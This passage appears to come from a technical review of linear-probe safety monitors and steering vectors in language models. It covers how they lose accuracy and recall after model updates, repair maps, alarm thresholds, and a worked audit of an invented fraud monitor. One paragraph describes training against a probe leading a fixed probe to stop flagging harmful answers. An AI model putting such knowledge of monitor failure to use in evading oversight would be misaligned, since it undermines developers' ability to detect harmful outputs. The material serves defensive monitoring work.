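For high-stakes situations, the median loss in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median loss in recall was almost 12 points. A team that tracked only AUROC would probably have ignored the change.

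Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found more reassuring results. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on another model's reasoning. The difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees from base model to successor, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe lookalikes.

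If the only change were a rotation by angle θ, and both groups had the same spread in every direction, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the new model. That predicts 82% to 86% for the reasoning models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' output, so the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

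The two studies agree where they overlap. Duan also used XSTest for the monitor in the last row of the table, and that monitor was the most stable of the four. Tsatsos's results for harmful-request probes don't show that a monitor for personal information would still work after the same update.

Tsatsos also found that the best layer changed when he left out different groups of prompts, ranging from 12 to 23 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5 14B. Using one fixed layer for each model worked about as well as using the best layer each time.

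Longer training can do more damage to probes, which fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026). Interventions also lose strength when moved between versions of a model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors from instruction-tuned or mathematics versions gave the base model between 28% and 74% of the improvement in mathematical reasoning that its own vectors gave. Training that penalises a model for setting off a monitor can also change what the monitored layer represents. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe stopped flagging harmful answers under such training, although a new probe could still have separated them from harmless ones.

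### Safeguards and their costs

The easiest precaution is to choose from a band of good layers instead of taking the one with the best score. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* takes the layer nearest the middle of the model among those within 0.005 of the best AUROC. This lowers AUROC by at most 0.005 on the data used for the choice. The layers in the band should work well on every kind of prompt the monitor will be used on, so a developer can rank layers by their worst result across several test sets. A layer with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.60 on two sets then ranks below one with 0.96 and 0.93.

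Steering can work about equally well at neighbouring sets of layers and still fail when applied to every layer at once. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), steering at layers 18 to 20 gave a style accuracy of 36.0%, and moving to layers 20 to 22 lowered accuracy by only one point. Steering at all 36 layers cut it to 2.5%, probably because each vector moved the activation by about a third of the activation's length and the changes added up.

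Reading several layers helps protect a monitor when a signal fades at one depth. It helps less when an update affects most layers at once, as LoRA did, or when the training data produce the same shortcut at every depth. It also means there are more weights to refit after each update.

The most direct protection is to repeat both sweeps after every model change. The intervention sweep uses most of the compute, since Raj's method takes 136 steered runs per behaviour in a 32-layer model. Quantization may need only a spot check, but any fine-tuning should be followed by a full test of the monitor and the intervention.

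If the monitor fails, the developer can try a repair that needs no labels. The old and new models both process the same ordinary prompts, and the developer fits a matrix A and a vector c so that A·h_new + c is as close as possible to h_old. Putting this into the old probe gives

score = (Aᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b)

This is another linear probe, so the repair adds no computation when the probe is used. Duan tested the repair separately on 216 cases, 111 of which needed it, and it succeeded in all 111. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as success, which is a lenient criterion, but probes for personal information and harmful requests returned to within 0.01 of their original AUROC. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a rotation alone recovered about half of the loss, while a general map of this kind restored the probes in all nine cases.

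The repair needs the old model, or its saved activations on a fixed set of prompts, so the developer should save those before replacing the model. A close fit doesn't guarantee a good monitor. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that when probes were transferred between different models, better alignment of the activations did not mean better transfer. Both kinds of repair apply to probes, and steering vectors still need their own test.

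To notice a failure, the team needs a fixed test set that it never uses for training or for choosing layers. Duan's limits are reasonable alarms. Under them, the team would investigate if the AUROC falls by 0.05 and stop relying on the monitor if the AUROC falls below 0.70. The team should add an alarm for recall at the threshold in use, because recall can change when all the scores shift by the same amount, while AUROC stays the same.

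Suppose that scores for harmful and harmless requests are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that harmful requests score 2.5 higher on average. The AUROC is then 0.96, and a threshold with 1% false alarms catches 57% of harmful requests. If an update lowers every score by 0.5, the AUROC is still 0.96, but the old threshold now catches 37%. Thresholds can also fail on new data. Tsatsos set thresholds to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but they caught 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection. A fixed set of test examples therefore needs new ones from time to time, with the old ones kept so that results remain comparable.

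The last safeguard is a check that doesn't use activations, such as a separate classifier that reads the conversation. A model update can change the activations but not the format of the classifier's input, though the classifier can miss anything that never appears in the text. Running it on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so it can be run on a random sample instead. If 1,000 of a million daily requests are high-stakes, a 1% sample contains about 10 of them. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag about 100 harmless requests, leaving people about 110 conversations to review each day. After 30 days, the sample would contain about 300 high-stakes requests. If the classifier finds nearly all of them, that is enough to estimate the monitor's recall with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

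### Auditing another team's choice

Readers can judge most published layer choices from a few facts, several of which *TRACE* (2026) reports. It chose each reading layer on one dataset and used a second only to check the choice. In a repeat for two of its models, the chosen layers' accuracy was within 0.25 percentage points of the best. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) instead reports the layer that scored highest on its test data, and states that this doesn't measure how well a procedure for choosing layers would do.

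The audit below is for an invented team with a 40-layer model. The team's monitor reads the prompt at layer 22 to detect requests for help with fraud. After an alarm, the software intervenes at layer 15 to steer the answer towards refusal. The team has since fine-tuned the model with LoRA.

| Question to ask | What the team reports | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Did separate data choose the layer and measure its score? | No, the same 400 prompts gave the AUROC of 0.970 | Selection error could add up to about 0.02 |
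| Do neighbouring layers perform similarly? | Layers 17 to 25 score 0.962 to 0.970 | The band is wide enough |
| Does the choice hold against similar harmless prompts? | Against questions about preventing fraud, layer 22 scores 0.88 and layer 25 scores 0.93 | Layer 25 looks safer |
| What is the recall at the allowed false-alarm rate? | At 1%, 63% on the original test and 25% against fraud-prevention questions | The headline figure is too optimistic |
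| Did steering tests choose the intervention layer, with random vectors and a count of reversals? | Refusal rises by 0.20, against 0.02 for random vectors, but falls on 22% of harmful prompts | The effect is real but unreliable |
| Has the team repeated the tests on the current model? | Only the monitor's AUROC, now 0.960 | The threshold and the steering are untested |
| Would anything outside the activations reveal a failure? | No | The team needs a text-based check |

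The auditor asks the team to rerun the original test at the old threshold. The monitor now catches 40% of fraud requests, with 0.3% false alarms. At 1,000 fraud requests a day, it catches 400 instead of the 630 the team expected. Resetting the threshold to allow 1% false alarms raises the number caught to 560, so most of the loss came from a shift in the scores.

Moving the monitor to layer 25 would lower AUROC by at most 0.008 on the original test and raise it by 0.05 against fraud-prevention questions. Those results come from the model before fine-tuning, so the team should compare the two layers again on the current model and test the better one on new prompts. The steering isn't ready to act as a safeguard. Until the team has retested it and found out why refusal falls on 22% of harmful prompts, requests that trigger an alarm should go to a separate classifier.
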